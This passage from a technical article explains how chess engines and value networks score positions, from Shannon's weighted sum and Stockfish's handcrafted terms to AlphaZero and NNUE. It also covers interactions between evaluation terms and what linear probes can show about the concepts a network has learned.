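# Additive handcrafted evaluation and learned value computation in game-playing networks

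## How engines and networks put a number on a position

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by looking ahead through possible continuations and scoring the positions it reaches. Its evaluation function scores a position, without searching ahead, as a single number for how good the position is for one side. From 1950 until about 2020, programmers mostly wrote this function by hand as a sum of separate scores, called engine terms, for such things as material, mobility and king safety. The strongest engines now rely on a value network, a neural network that learns from a very large number of examples to output the evaluation or expected result of a position.

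The change from handcrafted to learned evaluation made it harder to tell what a position's score is based on. Researchers have looked inside the network for the concepts that chess players and engine programmers use to judge positions, such as mobility. But training corrects the network only for errors in the final number, so the network doesn't have to compute mobility, or add it to a sum if it does. The assumptions a researcher makes by looking for each engine term depend on how the two kinds of evaluation produce their numbers.

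### The evaluation function inside a search

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained why an engine needs an approximate evaluation. In principle every chess position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black, so a perfect evaluation would take only the values +1, 0 and −1. Nobody has a practical way of computing it. Assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves, Shannon estimated that there are 10^120 variations from the starting position. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He proposed searching a few moves deep and applying an approximate evaluation to the positions reached.

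The machine then works backwards from those scores using the minimax rule. It takes the lowest score where the opponent is to move, because the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the machine, and the highest score where it is to move itself. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that leads to +1. The method works only if the search stops at quiet positions, because a score taken in the middle of a queen exchange is meaningless when one side is a queen ahead for only a single move.

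For the evaluation itself Shannon wrote down a weighted sum. In a slightly shorter notation than his it is:

f = 200·ΔK + 9·ΔQ + 5·ΔR + 3·(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5·(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1·ΔM + …

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and M is mobility, for example the number of legal moves. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn, material gives 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. If White also has one more isolated pawn than Black, the formula subtracts 0.5, whatever else is on the board. If White has five fewer legal moves as well, it subtracts another 0.5, and the position comes out level.

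Shannon gave the formula only as an illustration and did not claim that chess works this way. He called the coefficients for pawn weaknesses and mobility rough estimates and wrote that many other terms belonged in the sum. He stressed that the maxims behind it hold "other things being equal", and he thought that particular positions could probably contradict any of them.

### The terms of Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation

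Stockfish, a free and open-source engine that has led most rating lists, carried Shannon's form to a high degree of refinement. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, list thirteen terms for version 14.1. The short descriptions below combine their account with the program's source code:

- Material: the value of the pieces, by type and by the square each one stands on.
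- Imbalance: bonuses for particular combinations of pieces, most notably a pair of bishops.
- Pawns: penalties for weaknesses such as isolated or doubled pawns.
- Knights: a bonus for a knight on a well-protected advanced square (an outpost).
- Bishops: a similar bonus, with a penalty for own pawns on squares of the bishop's colour.
- Rooks: a bonus for standing on a file free of one's own pawns.
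- Queens: a penalty for exposure to a pin or a discovered attack.
- Mobility: the number of useful squares that each piece attacks.
- King safety: the pawn shelter around the king, the enemy pieces that attack nearby squares, and the checks available to them.
- Threats: attacks on enemy pieces, especially badly protected ones.
- Passed pawns: the prospects of promotion for pawns that no enemy pawn can stop.
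- Space: safe squares on the central files on a player's own side of the board.
- Winnable: a correction for how hard it will be to turn the advantage into a win.

In a copy of the Stockfish source code whose copyright line runs to 2022, the main routine starts from material and imbalance. It then adds White's score minus Black's for pawns, individual pieces, mobility, king safety, passed pawns, threats and space. Pálsson and Björnsson write the evaluation as a sum in which every term has weight 1.0, because the programmers had already set the size of each bonus inside its term. Some terms contain nonlinear steps, and a term called Winnable adjusts the total of the others. The code can also print a table of each term's contribution, so a user can see why a position got its score.

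### Two kinds of value network

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), learned by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) describes its network in detail. The input is a stack of 8 × 8 planes, with one number per square. Twelve planes mark where each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand in the current position. Others record repetitions, the side to move, castling rights and move counters. With the seven preceding positions included, the stack has 119 planes, none of which contains a term from an engine's handcrafted evaluation.

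Twenty residual blocks then process the board. Each block takes the activations of the previous one, computes a correction to them with two layers of convolutions (filters that combine each square with its neighbours), adds the correction on, and sets negative results to zero:

z(l) = ReLU( z(l−1) + g(z(l−1)) )

Here z(l) denotes the activations after block l, g is the correction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each block outputs 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 in all. The last block feeds two small output networks, the policy head and the value head. The policy head gives a probability for each move. The value head ends in a tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and outputs the expected result of the game, where −1 is a certain loss and 1 is a certain win.

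During training, AlphaZero played games against itself, choosing each move with a tree search that ran the network 800 times. Gradient descent then adjusted the network to better predict the moves and results of those games, using only each game's result as the target for the value output.

Stockfish's search visits an enormous number of positions, so it uses an evaluation network called NNUE that runs very fast on an ordinary processor. The name stands for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the letters reversed. Yu Nasu designed the architecture for shogi in 2018, and other programmers ported it to chess. Each input records whether a piece of a given type stands on one given square while the king stands on another. In *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived wiki article, the programmer Ronald de Man explains that the first layer has a learned list of 256 numbers for each input. The layer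 adds up the lists for the inputs that are true of the position, plus a constant list. It does this once relative to the white king and once relative to the black king, which makes 512 numbers. When a piece other than a king moves, the program subtracts the list for the old square and adds the one for the new square instead of recomputing the whole sum.

The network then clips each of the 512 numbers to a fixed range and passes the results through small layers. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, these layers had 32 units, 32 units and a single output in the first version of Stockfish's network, with a ReLU after each of the two hidden layers. Because of the clipping and the ReLUs, the effect of moving one piece can depend on where all the others stand. If the network just took a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, each fact about piece placement would contribute separately to the evaluation.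 Later versions grew, and a more recent Stockfish source file sets the first layer at 3,072 numbers and the next two at 15 and 32. By version 14.1, the developers had also given the network a separate path from input to output that only adds up contributions.

NNUE was also trained to predict a number, but that number was an engine's evaluation of the position rather than the result of a game. The developers trained the original networks on evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. If the handcrafted evaluation produced those scores, its terms shaped the target indirectly, but the network still received only the total. For the networks in Stockfish 18, released in 2026, the developers used more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, an open-source AlphaZero-style engine.

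### How the network displaced the handcrafted terms

The Stockfish developers merged NNUE into their program on 6 August 2020, and for a time users could choose between the network and what the developers called the "classical" evaluation. In a test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a score of about 63%, or a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

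The old code still had a minor role. In the 2022 source code, the engine used it when one side had a decisive material advantage and more than seven pieces remained, because in those positions the handcrafted sum was faster and accuracy mattered less.

Stockfish's developers removed its handcrafted evaluation in July 2023, though some accounts give other dates. A build made from the commit (the recorded change to the code) that removed it, listed as *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), has a timestamp corresponding to 11 July. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) lists a follow-up commit, dated 13 July, that tidied the code "after removal of classical evaluation". *SF wiki exploration*, a post on the chess site Lichess, gives August 2023, quoting Stockfish's own wiki. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish* article credits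 version 16, released on 30 June 2023, with the removal. The first numbered release without the handcrafted evaluation was Stockfish 16.1.

Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the commit message in which the developers gave their reasons. The old evaluation made up roughly a quarter of the program and had become unimportant for playing strength. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the engine by about 2 Elo points. The developers had also kept the code because they hoped it would supply further inputs to the network or ideas for the search, but that hope "did not materialize".

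This is weak evidence about what happens inside the network. If engine terms do not help as extra inputs, the network may already compute something equivalent, or it may have no use for them. The message contains match results for the removal but none for networks with engine terms as inputs, so it does not show which explanation is correct. Stockfish also still uses some handcrafted quantities. A later version of the source contains a plain material count, and for version 18 the developers added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. These inputs enter at the first layer, and the network learns how to use them.

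### Additive evaluations and interactions

A function is additive when it equals a sum of parts and each part depends on one term only. For terms t1 to tn this means:

f = f1(t1) + f2(t2) + … + fn(tn)

Each term in an additive evaluation can be nonlinear. For example, a mobility score may rise steeply for the first few squares a piece can reach and then flatten out. However, the effect of one term cannot depend on the value of another. Such dependence is called an interaction, and it is measured as the part of the joint effect that remains after subtracting the separate effects.

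White's two bishops make a simple case. Take a position in which White has both, and suppose that an evaluation gives it +0.5. Without the dark-squared bishop the same evaluation gives −3.0, without the light-squared bishop also −3.0, and without either −6.0 (the figures are invented). Starting from no bishops, either bishop alone is worth 3.0. Separately they come to 6.0, but together they raise the score by 6.5. The interaction is the remaining 0.5:

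f(both) − f(light only) − f(dark only) + f(neither) = 0.5 + 3.0 + 3.0 − 6.0 = 0.5

Adding the dark-squared bishop raises the evaluation by 3.0 when the light-squared bishop is missing and by 3.5 when it is present. The difference between these two increases is the same 0.5.

Shannon's formula gives exactly zero extra value for having both bishops, since it counts every bishop as 3. An engine with an Imbalance term adds a bonus for the pair. Its evaluation can still be additive over terms, because the whole bonus is inside one term, but it is not additive over pieces. A claim that an evaluation is additive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which parts are summed.

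Whether advantages add also depends on the scale. Suppose White can gain two advantages in an otherwise even position, each worth 1 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Leaving draws aside, the two advantages add exactly on the log-odds scale, but they no longer do once the log-odds are converted to probabilities or to expected results between −1 and 1.

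| White's advantages | Log-odds | Win probability | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Both | 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Interaction | 0 | −0.08 | −0.16 |

One advantage raises the win probability from 0.50 to 0.73, and the other raises it only from 0.73 to 0.88. The position is the same in both columns, so the negative interaction comes entirely from the curve flattening as it approaches certainty.

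AlphaZero's value is on the scale shown in the last column. Even if its network simply added up its terms before applying the tanh, an analysis of the output would find interactions between them everywhere, strongest in lopsided positions. Inverting the tanh before the analysis would remove these interactions. In Stockfish, a score of 1.0 used to mean an advantage of one pawn. The Stockfish documentation now equates it with a 50% chance of winning, partly because NNUE's evaluation depends much less on material.

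An engine's playing strength does not always show which scale is right for its scores, because minimax only compares scores, and any transformation that keeps their order leads to the same move. AlphaZero's tree search averages values, so the scale does affect its play.

Some interactions between features remain however the score is rescaled. A king in the middle of the board is a liability while the queens are on and usually an asset in the endgame. Because the effect changes sign, no order-preserving transformation of the score can reduce it to a sum of separate terms for each feature.

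### Concepts, probes and r²

To look for an engine term inside a network, a researcher first has to make it measurable. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function, fixed in advance, that assigns a number to a position. For example, a concept can be 1 if the player to move has a pair of bishops and 0 otherwise. Stockfish's mobility score and its total evaluation are also concepts. McGrath and colleagues used the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation as concepts and wrote 116 more.

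A probe is a small model that someone trains to predict a concept from the network's internal activations, while the network itself stays fixed. For concepts with a continuous range McGrath and colleagues used a weighted sum:

prediction = w1·z1 + w2·z2 + … + b

The z's are the activations at one layer. Each probe learns its weights w and constant b from 100,000 positions, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and is tested on 30,000 others. A concept is linearly decodable at that layer if such a weighted sum predicts it well.

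The usual measure of how well is r², the share of the concept's variance that the predictions account for:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Suppose mobility is 10, 20 and 30 in three test positions and the probe predicts 12, 20 and 28. The squared errors sum to 8 and the squared deviations from the mean of 20 sum to 200, so r² is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. A perfect probe would score 1, and one that always predicts the mean would score 0.

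### Three claims behind one word

Someone who calls a value network additive, or who probes it for each engine term as though it were, may have any of three things in mind:

1. The output is a sum of terms.
2. Each term has its own variable inside the network, a quantity set aside for it that later layers can use apart from the others.
3. That variable is linearly decodable.

A good probe result is direct evidence only for the last claim, and only in the layer under study. In a network, each of these claims can be true without the next one being true. They are easy to confuse because they are mostly true together in a handcrafted engine, where the programmer names each term, stores its value and adds it to the total.

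A program can compute a sum without storing each term separately. Stockfish's Material score, for example, includes both what a piece is worth and how well it is placed. If a knight is worth 3.0 and gains 0.3 on a good square, the program can look up 3.3 in a table and add it to a running total. The total equals the sum of the piece values plus the sum of the placement bonuses, but the program never stores the two sums separately. A network could combine mobility and space in the same way.

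Even when a network stores a variable separately, a weighted sum may not be able to recover it. Suppose the size of one unit's value represents the danger to a king, and its sign is positive for a kingside attack and negative for a queenside attack. In four positions the unit's values are 2, −2, 4 and −4, so the danger is 2, 2, 4 and 4. The best linear probe on this unit predicts the mean of 3 every time, giving an r² of 0. Two ReLU units in the next layer can still recover the danger if one passes on the positive values and the other passes on the negative values with the sign reversed. A linear probe on that layer would have an r² of 1.

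A network can represent every term in linearly decodable form without adding the terms together. For example, one unit might hold White's material lead, another might hold a factor between 0 and 1 for how winnable the position is, and the output might be their product. A linear probe could recover both values exactly. But a higher factor raises the output when White is ahead and lowers it when White is behind, so the output is not a sum of the two terms on any scale.

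## How additive the handcrafted evaluations were

Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation multiplied part of the score by an estimate of how winnable the position was. It also squared the danger to each king and adjusted the value of pieces according to the other pieces present. Programmers of checkers, backgammon and Othello engines had moved away from plain sums decades earlier, and several of them wrote down why. A researcher who expects a network to add up engine terms therefore expects something that the handcrafted evaluations did only in part.

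### King danger

The formulas below come from Debian's copy of the source code of Stockfish 12, released in 2020, except where a later copy is mentioned. Most scores in the code are pairs, with one number for the middlegame and one for the endgame. They are in internal units, and *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (VandeVondele, 2022) gives the old evaluation's endgame value for a pawn as 208 units.

For each king the program counts up a danger number D. These are some of the items in the count:

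- A check that the attacker can give safely on the next move: 792 for a knight, 645 for a bishop, 1,084 for a rook, 772 for a queen, and more if the piece has several such checks.
- Each weakly defended square around the king: 185.
- The number of attacking pieces multiplied by the sum of their weights, which are 81 for a knight, 52 for a bishop, 44 for a rook and 10 for a queen.
- The attacker's lead in the middlegame mobility score.
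- A deduction of 873 if the attacker has no queen.

If D exceeds 100, the program subtracts a penalty from the defender's score:

middlegame penalty = D² / 4096

endgame penalty = D / 16

Suppose that other features of an attack have already brought D to 400. The attacker then gains a safe bishop check, a safe knight check, or both, and nothing else changes. With fractions dropped, as in the program, the penalties are:

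| Safe checks | D | Middlegame penalty | Endgame penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 39 | 25 |
| Bishop | 1,045 | 266 | 65 |
| Knight | 1,192 | 346 | 74 |
| Both | 1,837 | 823 | 114 |
| Interaction | 0 | 250 | 0 |

In the middlegame, the two checks together lower the defender's score by 250 units (about 1.2 pawns) more than the sum of their separate penalties. In the endgame, the combined penalty equals that sum.

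The developers intended this difference. In *Dev Builds » 20190409-1735*, 31m059 (2019) explained that the penalty should grow rapidly in the middlegame and more slowly in the endgame. Earlier, in *Dev Builds » 20180730-0626*, Nicolet (2018) had added a measure of "tropism", roughly how strongly enemy pieces attack the king's part of the board. He expected it to act mainly through the squared term, where its effect depends on the checks and pins already counted in D. The changed engine won 5,782 and lost 5,523 of 32,872 games at the slower of two time controls, a gain of about 3 Elo points. This gain includes any effect the new measure had without interacting with other terms.

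Other engines used different formulas for the same purpose. In one scheme described on the Chessprogramming Wiki's *King Safety* page, the program adds up the value of all attacks near the king and multiplies the total by a weight that depends on the number of attackers. The weight is 0% for one attacker, 50% for two and 75% for three.

All these interactions occur within one term, King safety. But mobility affects the total both through its own term and through D. If White's middlegame mobility score rises by 100 units, the Mobility term rises by 100. The penalty for danger to Black's king also rises, by 51 units if D was 1,000 and by 100 if D was 2,000. The same change in mobility is therefore worth more when the enemy king is already in danger, and the Mobility term doesn't include this effect.

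This link mattered little for playing strength. In comments in the later copy of Stockfish's *evaluate.cpp*, which has a 2022 copyright line, the programmers estimate that the mobility item in D is worth about 0.5 Elo points, compared with about 24 for the missing-queen deduction and 15 for weak squares. The Chess Programming Wiki warns that hidden dependencies between features make an evaluation hard to maintain. It calls the usual division into linear and nonlinear evaluation arbitrary and refers instead to first-order and second-order terms.

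### Material imbalance

Stockfish's Imbalance term adjusts the value of each piece according to which others are on the board. For one side it has the form:

imbalance = Σ_i n_i · ( Σ_{j≤i} a_ij · n_j + Σ_{j<i} b_ij · m_j )

Here n_i is the side's own number of pieces of type i, and m_j is the opponent's number of type j. The types, in order, are bishop pair, pawn, knight, bishop, rook and queen. The bishop pair is an artificial "piece" whose count is 1 when a side has more than one bishop. The coefficients a and b are constants the programmers tuned. The program subtracts Black's result from White's and divides the difference by 16.

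The coefficients in Stockfish's *material.cpp*, also from the later copy, show how much the value of the bishop pair depends on the rest of the material. If White has traded a knight for one of Black's bishops and all the other pieces are still on the board, the terms containing White's bishop pair add up to about 86 units in the middlegame. After a queen exchange, the same terms add up to about 105, an increase of almost a tenth of a pawn.

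In *Stockfish - material balance/imbalance evaluation*, a discussion on the TalkChess programmers' forum, the Stockfish developer Joona Kiiski summed up the idea as pieces affecting each other's value. He put the gain at perhaps 15 Elo points, less than the team had expected. His colleague Marco Costalba recalled that tuning the coefficients took more than a month, because changing them made almost no difference to the engine's results. The interactions therefore helped enough to be worth keeping, but an engine with noticeably different coefficients could have played about as well.

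### Game phase

The program blends the middlegame and endgame scores according to how much material remains:

evaluation = φ · middlegame score + (1 − φ) · endgame score

The phase φ depends on the total value of all pieces other than pawns and kings. It is 1 when most of these pieces are still on the board, falls linearly as their total value drops, and reaches 0 in the endgame.

A rook that attacks 14 useful squares gets a mobility bonus of 62 units in the middlegame, 172 in the endgame, and 117 halfway between. The blend depends on the total material, so an exchange of queens on the other side of the board changes the value of the rook's mobility. The same weight φ blends every term, so the evaluation is still a sum of the blended terms. Pálsson and Björnsson used these blended values in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, so the value of any term in their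 data depends partly on the total material.

### Winnable, and why the terms add up exactly

A code excerpt on a University of Vermont course page shows that the program adds up all the other middlegame terms and then passes the total to the function that computes the Winnable correction.

That function starts with a number called complexity. It adds 12 for each pawn, 9 for each passed pawn and 21 if there are pawns on both sides of the board, and subtracts 110. Some further items depend mostly on the kings. For the endgame score E, the program then computes:

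corrected E = s · (E + c)

The number c is the complexity, signed so that a positive complexity enlarges the lead and a negative one shrinks it, though never past zero. The factor s is usually at most 1 and is smaller in endings that tend to be drawn. The middlegame score has no such factor, but it gets a correction similar to c that can only shrink the lead.

In a rook ending with four pawns, all on one side of the board, so little material is left that only the endgame score counts. If none of the pawns is passed and the other items are zero, complexity is 48 − 110 = −62. If s is 36/64, as it is in certain rook endings, and the other terms give White a lead of 162, the program computes (162 − 62) · 36/64 and gets 56. It records the difference, 56 − 162 = −106, as the Winnable term.

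If White's mobility score then improves by 64, the other terms add up to 226, the corrected score is 92, and Winnable becomes −134. The total rises by only 36, even though the Mobility term rose by 64. If Black had been 162 ahead in the same ending, Winnable would have been +106. Its sign depends on which side is ahead, which can be calculated only by adding up the other terms.

The printed table of terms adds up because the program records whatever change the correction makes to the total as one more term. Any function can be written as a sum this way. For example, NNUE's evaluation equals the sum of Stockfish's handcrafted terms plus one extra term, defined as the difference between the two evaluations. This is true for every position but gives no information about how NNUE works. Describing an output as a sum of terms is informative only if something restricts what each term may depend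 on.

These corrections were a substantial part of the evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson measured how much of the variance in Stockfish's handcrafted score each of its thirteen terms accounted for. They used Shapley values, which average a term's contribution over the different combinations of other terms it could be added to. Material accounted for 57.3%, Winnable for 14.7%, King safety for 8.6% and Imbalance for 7.6%. The last three together make up 31%, though not all of that is interaction, since each also has parts that simply add.

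The table omits a few steps. After the correction, the program rounds the score to a multiple of 16 and adds a small bonus for the side to move. It also shrinks the result by 1% for each half-move since the last capture or pawn move, which scales every term by the same factor.

### Why engine builders left the plain sum

The early learning programs began with a weighted sum because it was easy to adjust. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel gave his program a list of board features that he called redundant and incomplete. The program had to learn for itself the sign and weight of each feature in a linear polynomial. After 8 to 10 hours of play, it could beat Samuel.

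A linear polynomial gives each feature one weight for all positions. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), replaced it with signature tables, which store a separate learned value for every combination of a few features. A later version of the scheme had 27 features in nine groups of three. Each group had its own table, and the three features took 7, 5 and 3 possible values, so the table had 7 · 5 · 3 = 105 entries. While studying recorded games, the program counted how often a combination belonged to the preferred move (A) and how often to a different one (D). The entry was then:

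C = (A − D) / (A + D)

A combination that occurred with 30 preferred moves and 10 others scored 0.5. The program reduced each table's output to five levels, fed these into three second-level tables, and fed the outputs of those tables into a single final table. Features in the same group could interact in any way, but those in different groups could interact only through the coarse five-level outputs. The programmer's choice of groups therefore determined which interactions the program could learn well.

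Samuel thought the tables, together with a better way of learning from recorded games, were much better than the polynomial. His program played much better, though it still could not outplay checkers masters. He had also improved the search, so the tables were not the only reason for the stronger play.

Hans Berliner found the same problem in backgammon. In *Backgammon AI* he argued that some features matter in the opening but don't matter in the endgame, and that a linear polynomial can at best assign a feature its average value. He also noted that Samuel's program had not improved when Samuel added interactions to the polynomial as products of features.

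Berliner's first remedy was to sort positions into classes and write a separate evaluation for each. *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG* (1977) reports that this improved the program's play but caused problems at the boundaries between classes. Suppose one class's formula gives a position +0.3 and the neighbouring class's formula gives an almost identical position +0.1 (invented figures). The program will then avoid moving from the first class to the second, although nothing on the board justifies it.

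Application coefficients removed the edges. The evaluation became:

v = a1(p) · f1(p) + a2(p) · f2(p) + …

Each f is a feature of position p, and each a measures how relevant that feature is in p. For instance, the risk of being hit matters only while the two players' pieces still have to pass each other, so its coefficient can fall gradually from 1 to 0. Because the coefficients depend on features of the position, the evaluation is not additive in the features. Stockfish's φ and s play the same role. Berliner, in *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains* (1979), credited the method with large performance gains and said that it made new knowledge easy to add. In *Making Judgments* (1980), he added that such smooth functions tend to outperform hand-coded case distinctions as the domain grows.

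In Othello the argument was about statistics. Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan, in *A Pattern Classification Approach to Evaluation Function Learning* (1988), collected positions from won and lost games. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the features of each group and scored a new position by comparing the two:

score = log p(features | win) − log p(features | loss)

If features vary together the same way in both groups, the squared and product terms cancel and the score is a weighted sum. Lee and Mahajan let the two groups differ, which leaves a term for every pair of features. They reported dramatic improvements over a linear evaluation that had already played at world-championship level.

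In *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (1995), by contrast, Michael Buro played versions of a strong Othello program against each other and found that logistic regression did better than this quadratic method. Logistic regression adds up weighted features on the log-odds scale, so here an additive rule beat one with pairwise interactions. This doesn't rule out interactions between the features, because the quadratic method derives its interaction terms by assuming that the features are normally distributed, and it can be inaccurate when they are not.

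In *From Simple Features to Sophisticated Evaluation Functions* (1998), Buro then had a program build the interactions itself by combining simple features into conjunctions, such as "a disc on the corner and a disc on the square next to it", and fitting a weight for each. In Othello, a disc next to an empty corner is usually a liability because it can help the opponent take the corner. With invented weights of −2 for the adjacent square, +5 for the corner and +3 for the conjunction, a disc on the adjacent square lowers the evaluation by 2 points if the player doesn't hold the corner and raises it by 1 point if the player does. The evaluation is still a weighted sum over conjunctions, but it is not additive over the original features.

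Many chess and Othello programs still used simpler sums because these are quick to compute during a deep search. In backgammon, where the dice make deep search impractical, Gerald Tesauro trained networks with a hidden layer, which can form their own combinations of inputs. In his *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), he tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval, a benchmark program with a linear evaluation. His networks did substantially better than those of Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair, who had trained theirs by making random changes and keeping those that won games. Tesauro hypothesized that this training had found only a linear approximation, even though the networks had hidden units. If he was right, training can miss interactions between inputs even when a hidden layer makes them possible, so one has to examine the trained network to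 know whether it uses them.

### One total, many ways to split it

Even where an evaluation is exactly a sum, the total does not determine the terms. For any quantity g that a program can compute from the position:

t1 + t2 = (t1 − g) + (t2 + g)

Take the position above in which White's bishop pair is worth 86 units, and suppose that Imbalance comes to 100 and Bishops to −20. A programmer who thinks that the bonus belongs with the bishops could move it there:

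| | Bonus under Imbalance | Bonus under Bishops |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | 100 | 14 |
| Bishops | −20 | 66 |
| Sum | 80 | 80 |

The engine gives every position the same score as before and plays the same moves, but White's bishops look like a slight weakness under one arrangement and an asset under the other. A researcher who trained probes on the two versions would be looking for different quantities under the same names, and could get different values of r².

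Stockfish makes many such choices in grouping its evaluation terms. A bishop aimed at the squares around the enemy king can earn a bonus under Bishops, though the bonus could equally count towards King safety. Stockfish counts the penalty for a rook shut in by its own king under Rooks, although it applies the penalty only when the rook's mobility is low. When Pálsson and Björnsson described positions by simple facts such as piece counts and the bishop pair, they left out Material and Imbalance to avoid representing the same thing twice.

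Training a network on a final number doesn't favor any one way of splitting that number into terms. A poor probe result for a term may therefore mean only that the network arranges the same knowledge differently. McGrath and colleagues' probes, for example, recovered Imbalance from AlphaZero only weakly. A network could represent the number of each piece and the presence of a bishop pair without forming Stockfish's polynomial, whose coefficients even the developers could barely determine. Probing for the piece counts and the bishop pair, or for the danger number D before the program squares it, would help distinguish a network that lacks the knowledge from one that uses a different formula.

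A good probe result can also mislead, especially for Winnable. In endings where complexity is zero and s is one half, Winnable is exactly minus one half of the sum of the other terms. A linear probe would therefore predict Winnable perfectly in those positions even if the network represented only that sum and had no separate variable for how winnable a position is.

Some labels are also zero because Stockfish 12 did not compute the term. To save time, it skips most terms when material, imbalance and pawns already give one side a lead of roughly seven pawns or more. The printed table then shows 0 for mobility and king safety, regardless of the position. In some simple endgames, the program calls a specialised routine and fills in no terms. If a researcher leaves such positions in the data, a probe has to learn when Stockfish skipped the calculation as well as what the term measures.

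## The view that a term can be probed without assuming a sum

A researcher can probe a network for one engine term at a time, even though the handcrafted evaluations were only partly sums. A probe's score depends on the activations at one layer and the researcher's labels, not on how later layers turn those activations into a value. If two networks are identical through their tenth block, and one then adds king safety to material while the other multiplies them, any probe on the tenth block gets the same score in both. Looking for king safety there therefore assumes nothing about what the network does with it next.

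Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) came close to running this comparison in *Playing Dumb*. They studied Maia-2, a chess transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. They collected positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into move probabilities, separately for each of 71 chess concepts. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on average. Every probe score stayed the same, because the activations under the final layer had not changed. The same reasoning applies to a final layer that outputs a value instead of move probabilities.

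The argument covers only what happens after the layer under study. If the network has already combined two terms, a probe may no longer recover either of them. Suppose that king safety and material each take the values 1 and 3, with all four combinations equally common. A linear probe for king safety would then get these scores:

| Contents of the layer | r² for king safety |
|---|---|
| King safety and material, stored separately | 1.00 |
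| Only their sum | 0.50 |
| Only their product | 0.44 |

A probe recovers king safety from a plain sum almost as poorly as from a product. A low probe score is therefore evidence against a separate, linearly decodable king safety variable in that layer, but it is almost no evidence about whether the network adds or multiplies.

### How McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero

The founding experiment for chess is the AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in the journal *PNAS* in 2022. They drew 100,000 games from the ChessBase archive, computed each concept from the position alone, removed duplicate positions, and sampled the training and test sets from the rest. For each concept, they then looked for the probe weights w that minimize

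loss = average of (prediction − concept)² + λ · Σ |w_i|

The first part penalizes errors and the second penalizes large weights. The researchers chose the penalty strength λ that worked best on positions outside the training set. The 100,000 training positions amount to only about six per weight, so without the penalty a probe could fit many accidental patterns.

For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the player to move is in check, the probe passes its weighted sum through an S-shaped curve that gives a number between 0 and 1. McGrath and colleagues balanced the dataset for each of these concepts so that the concept was present in half the positions. They rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, which means a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

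They trained a separate probe for every concept at each of the 20 blocks, and repeated this for versions of the network saved during a million training steps. Their what–when–where plots show how well a linear probe predicts a concept at each depth and stage of training.

A high score could come from the input or the probe rather than from what the network learned, so the study included three controls. Probes on the raw input show what can be computed from a weighted sum of piece placements. The difference in the number of pawns is an extreme case, because adding 1 for each of one side's pawns and subtracting 1 for each of the other's gives it exactly. Probes on a network with random weights show what can be decoded before training. Finally, probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere, so a probe could not do well just by memorizing its training positions.

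Without the random-weights control, someone probing a trained network could credit training with concepts that were already detectable before it. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, applied the same method to networks that learned chess through self-play on 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards. On the larger board, their probes detected a material advantage and an available checkmate before training. They attributed this to the network's size and its residual connections, which carry information from the input past each block.

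None of these probes tests how AlphaZero combines concepts. McGrath and colleagues looked at that separately, by regressing the network's value output on concepts.

### What the probes found

For many concepts, McGrath and colleagues found low scores on the raw input and in the untrained network, and the scores often stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that point in training, scores rose quickly with network depth and levelled off, typically by block 10. The researchers concluded that the network finishes the computations relevant to these concepts fairly early, and that the later blocks select moves or compute features that were not on their list of concepts.

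Stockfish 8's total score followed this pattern. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues report an r² above 0.75 from block 10 onwards, which means that the probe's typical error is less than half the typical spread of the scores. AlphaZero had therefore learned much of the same information through self-play alone.

How impressive 0.75 is depends on what a much simpler predictor could achieve. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe score with a floor, the r² attainable from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the r² attainable from all of it:

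share of headroom recovered = (r² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

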